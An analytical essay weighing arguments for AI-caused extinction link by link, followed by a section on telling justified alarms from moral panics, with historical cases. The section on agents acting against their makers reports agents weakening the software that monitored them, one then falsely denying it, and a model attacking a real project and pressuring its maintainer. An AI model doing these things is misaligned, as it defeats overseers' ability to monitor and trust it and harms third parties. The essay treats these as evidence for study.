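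Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the most uncompromising version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three premises that they defend at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* explains the idea that rapid self-improvement would warp whatever values people had tried to give the system, and that keeping humans alive would be an inefficient way to get whatever it ended up wanting.

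Many AI researchers who warn of extinction are less certain. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is compatible with expecting humanity to survive. Christiano predicts a permanent loss of control only if alignment doesn't improve, and even then he wrote only that "most people could die", in a post that Axios quotes.

In a review of the book, Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These call for different kinds of evidence, so it helps to break the scenario into five links:

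1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. AI speeds up AI research, which leaves little time to prepare.
3. An AI system acts against its makers' intentions.
4. People fail to notice this or to correct it.
5. The system is able to kill nearly everyone, and does.

### More capable AI

The complaint that AI companies exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do has held up poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who read a leader's "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. In March 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026,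 but it reached 94% by September.

Forecasts that covered only 2025 were more accurate. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median forecaster expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year, and the best result was 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points, and hacking is one of the skills that matter most to the extinction scenario.

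The sharpest academic dissent came from El Louadi, who argued on 30 November 2025 that none of the phenomena the extinction argument requires had ever appeared. He thought research spending was producing smaller and smaller improvements. Annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already answers 90% of the questions correctly can gain at most ten points. On FrontierMath, scores rose from about 2% to above 90% in less than two years.

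The extinction scenario requires AI that is competent at nearly everything, and exam results don't establish that it can run a company or a war. Superintelligence is therefore an extrapolation from the observed growth in capability, though a plausible one. Even Marcus, who disputes that machines are superintelligent now, presumes that they eventually will be.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress could outrun people's ability to check it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that work, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. Each participant described experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent ran them for everyone on a single chip, with at most 40 hours of computing.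 The best expert attempt at each problem served as the standard.

The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months.

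The same experiments also give sceptics some support. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled at a steady rate of about once every 15 months. The problems also had clear scores, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with only four problems, this could be chance.

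Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the scientific literature. The human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so a great deal of useful AI research may not require invention. Still, the models' results seem to support Klainerman's doubt that AI can keep improving itself without people supplying the ideas. In mathematics, however, AI systems have proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

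El Louadi wrote that AI's progress showed no inflection point, but Jaffe and Sherburn place the break in their trend at 11 December 2025, eleven days after his paper. He had conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. His claim that nobody has seen an AI system improve itself repeatedly without human direction still stands, as far as the public record shows.

People have observed AI speeding up part of AI research, but the claim that this acceleration will become self-sustaining is extrapolated from less than a year of data. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

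### Agents that act against their makers' intentions

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

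In July, during a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it describes replaying the situation. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make attacks less frequent, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model's stated principles are evidently a poor guide to its conduct. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the system differed from the one ordinary customers use.

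Seymour denies that regularities in a model's output amount to goals, which bears directly on such cases. Up to a point, this doesn't matter, because we can predict that a chess program will respond to a threat to its king without settling whether it wants to win. Similarly, an agent that keeps finding ways around whatever blocks its task is a problem for the people in its way, whether or not it has goals.

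But the objection becomes stronger when people extrapolate from tests to the extinction scenario, in which an AI system pursues the same unwanted aim for months, across many situations, while concealing it. A pattern seen in one test may not appear in another. Anthropic's prospectus reported no evidence of such an aim behind its models' break-ins. El Louadi similarly argues that sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is the opposite of cold, independent purpose. He is right that it looks nothing like a plan to seize power, but it is still a failure to do what the makers wanted, and an agent that behaves as if it wants to please may also hide its mistakes.

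We also can't infer from the 19 cases how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and outsiders don't know how many millions of tasks its agents completed without trouble. Agents have now been observed disobeying instructions during a task, but the idea that an AI has a lasting aim of its own is still conjecture.

### Noticing and correcting the problem

The public record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. It does show some slow responses. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September.

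Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making AI safe. To do that, the systems would need good judgement about which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic tested this judgement on 92 pairs of research proposals, using experienced safety researchers' choices of the better proposal in each pair as the answers. Another human researcher would agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance or below it. The test is small and the skill is subjective, but if models are good at research with a clear score and poor at research without one, AI could speed up capabilities research before it speeds up safety research.

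The best evidence against the feared outcome is that today's systems still lack most of the abilities they would need to escape human control. Axios reports that the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by a large group of experts, judged current systems incapable of causing such a loss of control. AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the British institute's replays, but their output also more often stated that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they were being observed. El Louadi writes that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but he gives no supporting measurements.

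People might also lose control without AI rebelling. Companies, courts and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out strikes, protests, new laws and changes of mind. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI may disrupt society before the technology does, an idea that fits Beck's thinking.

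Events in 2026 partly support his objection, since the Sanders bill followed Coxon's resignation by about two weeks. But people can only resist what they can see, so his objection is much stronger against slow scenarios than fast ones. People have observed individual failures of oversight but can still only guess whether oversight of a far more capable system would fail.

### Killing nearly everyone

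Even if all of this happened and nobody could control an AI system with dangerous aims, humanity might still survive. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent AI with a motive would annihilate the whole species. He thinks the people who warn of extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. Josh Marshall, who wrote Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, agrees that most of them know very little about the fields in which they imagine the fatal event.

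Some of them have tried to describe how extinction would happen. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle, it kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker responds with open disbelief. He also remarks that 2027, the year the AI Futures Project considered most likely, was then about six weeks away, although the scenario doesn't have people dying until 2030.

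Neither disbelief nor a detailed story is much of an argument about whether AI will cause extinction. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. *AI 2027* is useful mainly because it shows what the AI would need. Computers depend on power stations, chip factories and repairs, all of which depend on people. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. So the scenario first requires an enormous robot industry, which nobody has built and which would be easy to notice.

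People who believe the warnings often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting the champion's moves. That is a fair answer to critics who demand an exact plan, but chess players start with equal pieces. A champion who started with only a king and a few pawns could lose to a beginner. An AI system would start without an army, factories or hands, and nobody knows how far intelligence could make up for this. The system might persuade or pay people to supply what it lacked.

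The other route to mass death is people using AI to make a biological weapon. In the best experiment on this, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. That counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn amateurs into weapon makers. It provides little evidence about trained scientists or later models, and none about a superintelligence acting for itself.

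Killing nearly everyone is also much harder than causing the worst disaster in history. A weapon that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against confident predictions of extinction but weaker against warnings of catastrophe. There is no direct evidence for this last link, only conjecture based on general reasoning about what a superior intelligence could do.

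### Do only 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction?

Critics sometimes cite a survey in which only 3% of AI scientists ranked extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL). People often attribute it to *Nature*, where Elizabeth Gibney discussed it in an April 2026 feature, *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?* The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. Of those answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk.

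The 3% figure for existential risk is correct, but no other worry was very common either. The most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and had further categories for disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%. On a similarly broad count, nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse, so the team's main finding still holds. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledged that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

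The researchers answered in June and July 2024, before the incidents that alarmed so many people in 2026. Only 7.6% of those invited took part. The results reflect reasonably well what AI researchers were thinking about that summer, but they are a poor guide to current views.

The 3% also does not contradict the 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher can give that outcome a 5% chance and still worry most about something else.

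Both surveys have critics. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey, said he regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. The University College London team was not neutral either, since it includes Jack Stilgoe, who has suggested that claims about existential threats may act as a smokescreen.

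### Why the probabilities differ so much

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the same technology. Newspapers usually put Hinton's estimate of the risk at 10% to 20%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thought it was more than 50%. (The lower figure may allow for the views of colleagues who disagree with him.) LeCun puts the risk well below 1%, lower than that of an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist. Using Hinton's higher figure, the two experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than fifty.

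People who estimate the risk from AI often have different events in mind. Hubinger's 10% is for extinction, while Amodei's 25% is for things going very badly. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the phrase in his title by asking what could be similarly bad. He also gives a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. With AI, everyone is exposed, but "AI" is much too vague to count as a hazard, and hardly anyone has measured the vulnerability.

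Even people who agree on the event can reach very different overall probabilities if they disagree moderately about each link. Suppose someone gives each of the five links the same chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the five chances gives the chance of the whole chain.

| Chance of each link | Chance of all five |
| --- | --- |
| 33% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 63% | 10% |
| 90% | 59% |

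The top row is close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 63% per step gives Hubinger's minimum. Two people could disagree by only thirty percentage points about each step and reach final estimates that differ by a factor of 25. Hubinger and the superforecasters may not have reasoned this way, and their forecasts covered different periods. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. Someone could cause a catastrophe by using AI to make a weapon, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

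Past performance doesn't settle whom to believe. Superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason to suspect that their extinction estimate is too low. But their forecast ran to 2100, so even someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 instead of 2030 would be allowing decades for it to cause extinction. Their low estimate may depend more on what they expect to happen after superintelligence arrives.

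AI insiders have a good record on technical questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo made about the years up to 2026. The technical predictions were mostly right, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture were mostly wrong. Whether people notice a dangerous system and stop it is largely a political question.

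Forecasting skill may not transfer to a question like extinction. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds. According to Pinker, Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

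### Can anyone calculate the chance of something that has never happened?

Marshall thinks these forecasts are misguided. He writes that people in Silicon Valley are putting probabilities on things for which they have no framework, in the spirit of a late-night argument in a student dormitory. The lack of past cases gives this objection some force, and it also means that nobody can check the forecasters' record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. We cannot test Hubinger's forecast this way because we cannot observe a hundred civilisations.

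People can sometimes calculate the chance of an event that has never happened. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe understood the physics well enough to calculate that this was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts. Engineers similarly combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate the chance of a kind of reactor accident that has never occurred.

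People have reasonable data on how quickly AI capabilities grow and some early data on how often AI agents disobey in tests. They have no equations for what a superintelligence would do and no failure rates for human control of one. A p(doom) figure therefore combines some measurement with a great deal of judgement. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the shorthand is unfortunate, because a listener will probably assume that someone has ruled out 1% and 40%.

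### What the evidence justifies

The evidence can still show that the most extreme positions are wrong. AI is already becoming more capable, speeding up research and sometimes disobeying, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million must mainly doubt two later steps, that people would fail to correct a dangerous system and that it could then kill nearly everyone. Even if they treated the earlier steps as certain, they would have to give each of these two a chance of about one in a thousand. Nobody has the evidence to justify that much confidence about machines that don't exist yet.

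Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite problem, because being 95% sure of the whole chain requires being about 99% sure of every link, including the one with no direct evidence.

There is good reason for serious concern, but no way to justify a particular number between these extremes. Two people could know all the same facts and reasonably give estimates of 1% and 20%. Hubinger's figure is best understood as a well-informed person's report of how worried he is.

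Further evidence could narrow the range of estimates. The low estimates would become hard to defend if researchers caught an AI system pursuing the same unwanted aim for weeks, across unrelated tasks, while hiding it from them. Finding a method that reliably exposed such aims, even in systems trained to conceal them, would make the high estimates hard to defend.

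## How can a justified warning be told from a manufactured alarm?

When nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe, people have to judge warnings about it in other ways. Beck said that the boundary between rationality and hysteria had blurred, and he left open who should redraw it. Three groups of social scientists have studied public alarm more closely than he did. They can explain how fear spreads, but they are much less help in deciding whether to be afraid.

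### Moral panics

At Easter 1964, groups of young people known as Mods and Rockers fought and broke windows in Clacton, an English seaside town. Newspapers gave the modest damage enormous coverage. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied such clashes and in 1972 published the classic account of what he called moral panics. In a moral panic, a group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, the mass media stereotype it, and editors, bishops and politicians condemn it. The excitement usually fades, though it may lead to new laws.

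*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) lists the five features by which Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda identify a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad agreement, disproportion and volatility (the fear comes and goes suddenly). All of these except disproportion would also describe how people react to a real bombing campaign. Telling a panic from a justified reaction therefore depends on judging whether the reaction is disproportionate, which requires a separate measure of the danger.

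The criminologist Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated, and he set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. Instead, he found that there was a great deal of it and that much of it was worse than he had imagined. The theory of moral panics had misled him, and he changed his view only after examining the evidence.

Goode thinks researchers can measure disproportion. His example, in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (2008), is the American scare over LSD. In 1966 the head of a state commission on narcotics called LSD more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men had gone blind after staring at the sun while on LSD. In 1967 *Science* published a poor study that linked the drug to chromosome damage, and a careful refutation four years later got far less attention. Meanwhile alcohol,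 which harms unborn children and can also make people believe they are invincible, caused no comparable outcry.

The comparison is convincing because plenty of people took LSD and many more drank alcohol, so researchers could count the injuries. They can't do that for a disaster that has never happened. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concludes that nobody can judge scientifically whether a reaction is proportionate, which seems too strong for LSD but is closer to the truth for an unprecedented danger. Goode also lists clues to exaggeration, such as false atrocity stories, rare outcomes treated as typical, and overheated vocabulary. These clues are useful but not conclusive, since his list of suspicious words includes "epidemic", which is sometimes accurate.

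Garland points out that sociologists have a term for reacting too much, "moral panic", and one for reacting too little to something terrible, "denial", which Cohen later wrote about, but none for reacting appropriately. They also apply the term "panic" selectively. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics declined to call the response a moral panic, though they admitted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland suspects that they thought it indecent to express scepticism in front of so many grieving people.

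People sometimes manufacture alarm for profit. Producers of acid house records tried to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves because outraged newspaper coverage would advertise their music for free. A parent who learned of the scheme would still have had to ask a doctor whether the drug was dangerous.

### Emergencies and amplifiers

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other researchers in Copenhagen studied what happens when a politician declares something a threat to survival. If the audience accepts the declaration, the politician can take measures that people would normally reject. They called this securitization. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) presents the theory as a tool for challenging emergency powers, and the theory gives good reason to be wary of the word "existential". But a government can use that word, and claim the same powers, whether the threat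 is an imaginary plot or a real plague. The criminologist Ian Loader complains that scholars of securitization, like those of moral panic, usually assume that an alarm is inflated without showing that it is.

He made the complaint in a symposium on a book by Rita Floyd, who has tried to fill this gap. Her *Symposium introduction* sets out conditions for justified emergency measures, modelled on just war theory. There must be a real threat to the survival of something worth protecting. The people who take the measures must sincerely intend to protect it, the expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the measures must have a better chance of success than milder ones. These conditions are sensible for a government that already knows the threat is real. When the threat itself is in dispute, no one can apply the first condition without first settling that dispute, but outsiders can still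 examine the others.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how scientists, agencies, journalists and friends strengthen or weaken a message about danger as they pass it on. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, yet it led to stricter rules, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and may have made people more afraid of other technologies. The public pays little attention to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, although the hazard is well documented.

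The distortion can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was examining EDB, a pesticide that can cause cancer. The agency knew that leaded petrol also exposed people to EDB through the air, but it concentrated on food and drinking water because the public was anxious about those. People who relied on the agency for information then heard only about the contaminated food and water.

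Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, because the public's response helps determine how much harm follows. That is reasonable for Three Mile Island, where public fear caused most of the cost. But like Beck's theory, it gives no way to judge whether people worry too much or too little. We can say that the public worries too little about radon only by going back to the technical estimates.

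### Frightening people on purpose

Some philosophers have defended deliberate dramatisation. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), Hans Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, explains his reasons: the effects of technology now reach further than anyone can predict, people discover what they value by imagining its loss because they recognise evil more readily than good, and nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. Jonas concluded that when the stakes are that high, decision-makers should give a prophecy of doom priority over a prophecy of bliss.

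Jonas meant a deliberate fear, not blind fright. A person threatened with a knife feels fear without trying, but hardly anyone feels it for people who will live in two hundred years, and Jonas thought we have a duty to cultivate that feeling. He also thought that a mere possibility is enough to reveal a moral principle. This is plausible for a thought experiment, since imagining a flood can show you what you would save from the house. But to decide whether to buy a boat, you also need some idea of how likely a flood is.

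As a guide to policy, Jonas's rule could support almost any alarm. It has the same weakness as the precautionary thinking that Beck took from François Ewald, because people can also prophesy doom about the precaution. An engineer might warn of runaway warming unless we cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, while an opponent might warn that the particles will ruin the monsoon and starve a billion people. The rule gives each warning priority over the other, so we still have to compare the evidence for them.

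Jonas also wondered whether saving the planet might one day require a benign tyranny, or what Plato called a noble lie. Critics found this alarming. Dinneen defends him by arguing that these remarks were themselves meant to frighten readers into changing their habits while they still had a choice. Even if Dinneen is right, experts who feel free to deceive the public for its own good make their warnings harder to rely on. If they would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, it has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that it is no evidence of the danger.

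Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher influenced by Jonas, observes that people can know about a danger without believing in it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of warning neighbours who ignore him, puts on mourning clothes and announces that many people have died. When they ask who died and when, he replies that they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help him build an ark "so that it may become false."

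Dupuy wants people to look back at the catastrophe as if it had already happened and ask what they should have done, but he strongly opposes announcing it as certain. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) attacks the French "collapsologists", among them Yves Cochet, who wrote that globalised society was certain to collapse around 2030 and that people could alter the course of the collapse only marginally. According to Dupuy, such talk spreads panic and, like complacency, discourages people from acting. He wants a prophecy to include both the disaster and its avoidance, with as little weight on the disaster as possible.

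This is good advice for someone who already knows a flood is coming. Anders's Noah knew from God, but a Noah who had invented the flood could have worn the same clothes and given the same speech. The roofer may be the most sensible person in the story, because he mentions evidence of a flood when he says it is raining over the mountains.

### High stakes and low thresholds

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price gives a more careful reason for listening to people who raise alarms. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. Suppose a $1 million inspection would reliably prevent a disaster. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the inspection is worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds one in a thousand. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the threshold falls to one in a million.

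Price uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of hospitals and courts. An emergency department admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. The two institutions are right to require different degrees of proof.

An obvious difficulty is that anyone can demand attention by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. Price replies that we must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. This reply works if the experts' estimates deserve trust, so even with the low threshold we still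 have to examine their evidence.

A small chance of disaster can justify an inspection, a stockpile or a delay while being far too small to justify a remedy that is itself dangerous. His hospital example also shows this limit, since doctors test nearly everyone with chest pain but don't operate on everyone they test. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. In a hundred such cases, that policy would deal with one real bomb and subject ninety-nine groups of innocent people to the same response.

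### Why a quiet outcome proves little

Waiting to see what happens may not show whether a warning was justified, because people who believe a warning often act on it, and if they act well, the disaster doesn't happen.

| | People act on the warning | People ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The danger is real | quiet, if the precautions work | disaster |
| The danger is imaginary | quiet | quiet |

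Three of the four outcomes look alike unless examined closely. Jonas thought it would be deeply unjust to mock alarmists if things turned out fairly well. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he wrote in a passage Dupuy quotes.

False prophets can also claim to have prevented the disaster they predicted. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, who expected the world to end on 21 December 1954. When it didn't, they concluded that their night-long vigil had spread so much light that God had spared everyone. The biologist Paul Ehrlich later suggested that his 1968 prediction of mass famine had helped to prevent it. But he had written that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", which rules out that defence. He might have had a case if he had written that they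 would starve unless farming improved.

A warning can be reasonable even if people ignore it and nothing happens. If ten dangers each have a 10% chance of happening and everyone ignores them all, probably at most one will happen. The people who warned about the others were still right to say 10%. A disaster also doesn't fully vindicate whoever predicted it, because some people predict disasters constantly.

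Hindsight is more useful when there is a comparison, such as a neighbouring country that took no precautions. Repairs can also leave evidence, since an engineer who replaces a cracked beam can show people the crack. But for most purposes, we have to judge a warning by what people could know when they heard it.

### Six tests

A manufactured alarm, in the sense used here, is fear that its promoters push beyond the evidence of the time. The most direct test is therefore to compare the claim with the evidence. Few members of the public can do that for atmospheric chemistry or military intelligence, so they also need signs that are easier to see and would be more common with a justified warning than with a manufactured one. Six questions seem to cover most of what is available in advance:

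1. Does the alarm stay within the evidence then available?
2. Can outsiders check it?
3. Do people with no stake reach the same view?
4. Does the warner bear costs and act consistently?
5. Does the proposed remedy fit the danger rather than the warner's interest?
6. Are the claims specific enough to fail, and does the warner revise them when they do?

Outside checking makes exaggeration risky, because a company that publishes its measurements can expect a rival to repeat them. Agreement among people with nothing to gain is also valuable if they looked at the evidence themselves.

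What warners give up, and whether they act consistently with their warnings, help show whether they believe what they say. Someone who warns that a bridge is unsafe but drives across it every morning is hard to take seriously. The proposed remedy can reveal a hidden motive, as when a man who reports burglars in the neighbourhood sells locks and recommends only his own. Specificity also matters, because other people can test a specific claim but can never disprove one like "something terrible may happen eventually".

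The questions don't have equal weight. Whether a warner has good measurements matters more than whether they are selfless or consistent. The answers also don't add up to a single score, because a warning can be well supported in one part and absurd in another.

### Four past alarms

The table applies the tests to four alarms, using what people could find out at the time.

| Test | Iraqi weapons, to March 2003 | Ozone layer, to September 1987 | Year 2000 computer bug, to December 1999 | Influenza, 2009 |
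| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the evidence | suspicion yes, certainty no | yes | faults yes, social collapse no | spread yes, severity unclear at first |
| Outsiders can check | yes, through inspectors | yes | yes | the virus yes, the advisers no |
| Disinterested agreement | on suspicion, not on war | yes | yes, on faults | yes, on spread |
| Costs and consistency | costly but inconsistent | mostly | mixed | mixed |
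| Remedy fits | no | yes | yes | mostly |
| Specific and revised | specific, not revised | yes | yes, by officials | yes, in Britain |

Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable in 2002. Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995 and failed to account for some old stocks. Governments that opposed a war also suspected it had kept some of those stocks. But Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and nothing the American government published supported that much confidence.

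United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported that after three months his team had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, said that resolving the remaining questions would take months. Cheney responded on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began four days later.

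A listener could see problems with the warning about Iraq's weapons without knowing that Iraq had no stockpiles. The most specific claims had failed, yet the people making them were no less certain. The war they proposed also didn't fit the danger, because inspectors were already looking for the weapons and removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Meanwhile, North Korea had expelled its inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Washington chose diplomacy. Beck was too pessimistic in treating the existence of Iraq's weapons as unknowable, since the inspectors were finding out when the war interrupted them.

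**The ozone layer.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the planet from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, sunlight breaks off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other laboratories could test the reactions, and researchers using balloons soon found CFCs at the expected heights. In 1976 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences supported the main claim, and two years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

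Molina and Rowland had nothing to sell, and the remedy was to stop releasing CFCs. Scientists also kept revising their figures. In 1979 the Academy estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, shortly before researchers announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

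The year 2000 bug arose because many older programs stored a year as two digits, so a computer would read 2000 as 1900. A pension system might calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Any programmer could check this by setting a test machine's clock forward, and many did. Consultants profited from the fear, but banks and airlines, which had no interest in paying for needless repairs, also concluded that the problem was real. *Unintended Consequences* puts the worldwide cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps $100 billion of it in the United States.

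Predictions of social collapse had far less support. They depended on faults spreading between systems faster than anyone could fix them, and no test on a single machine could show that. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Some evidence came in April 1999, when Canada, Japan and New York State started their financial years and certain accounting programs first had to handle dates in 2000, but little went wrong. By the autumn John Koskinen, who led the American government's preparations, expected no major national disruption.

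The Y2K date change caused mostly minor failures, even in countries that had done little to prepare. Sceptics reasonably take this as evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary. It is better evidence than the lack of serious trouble in countries that had spent heavily, but it isn't conclusive, because the less prepared countries often relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had paid for.

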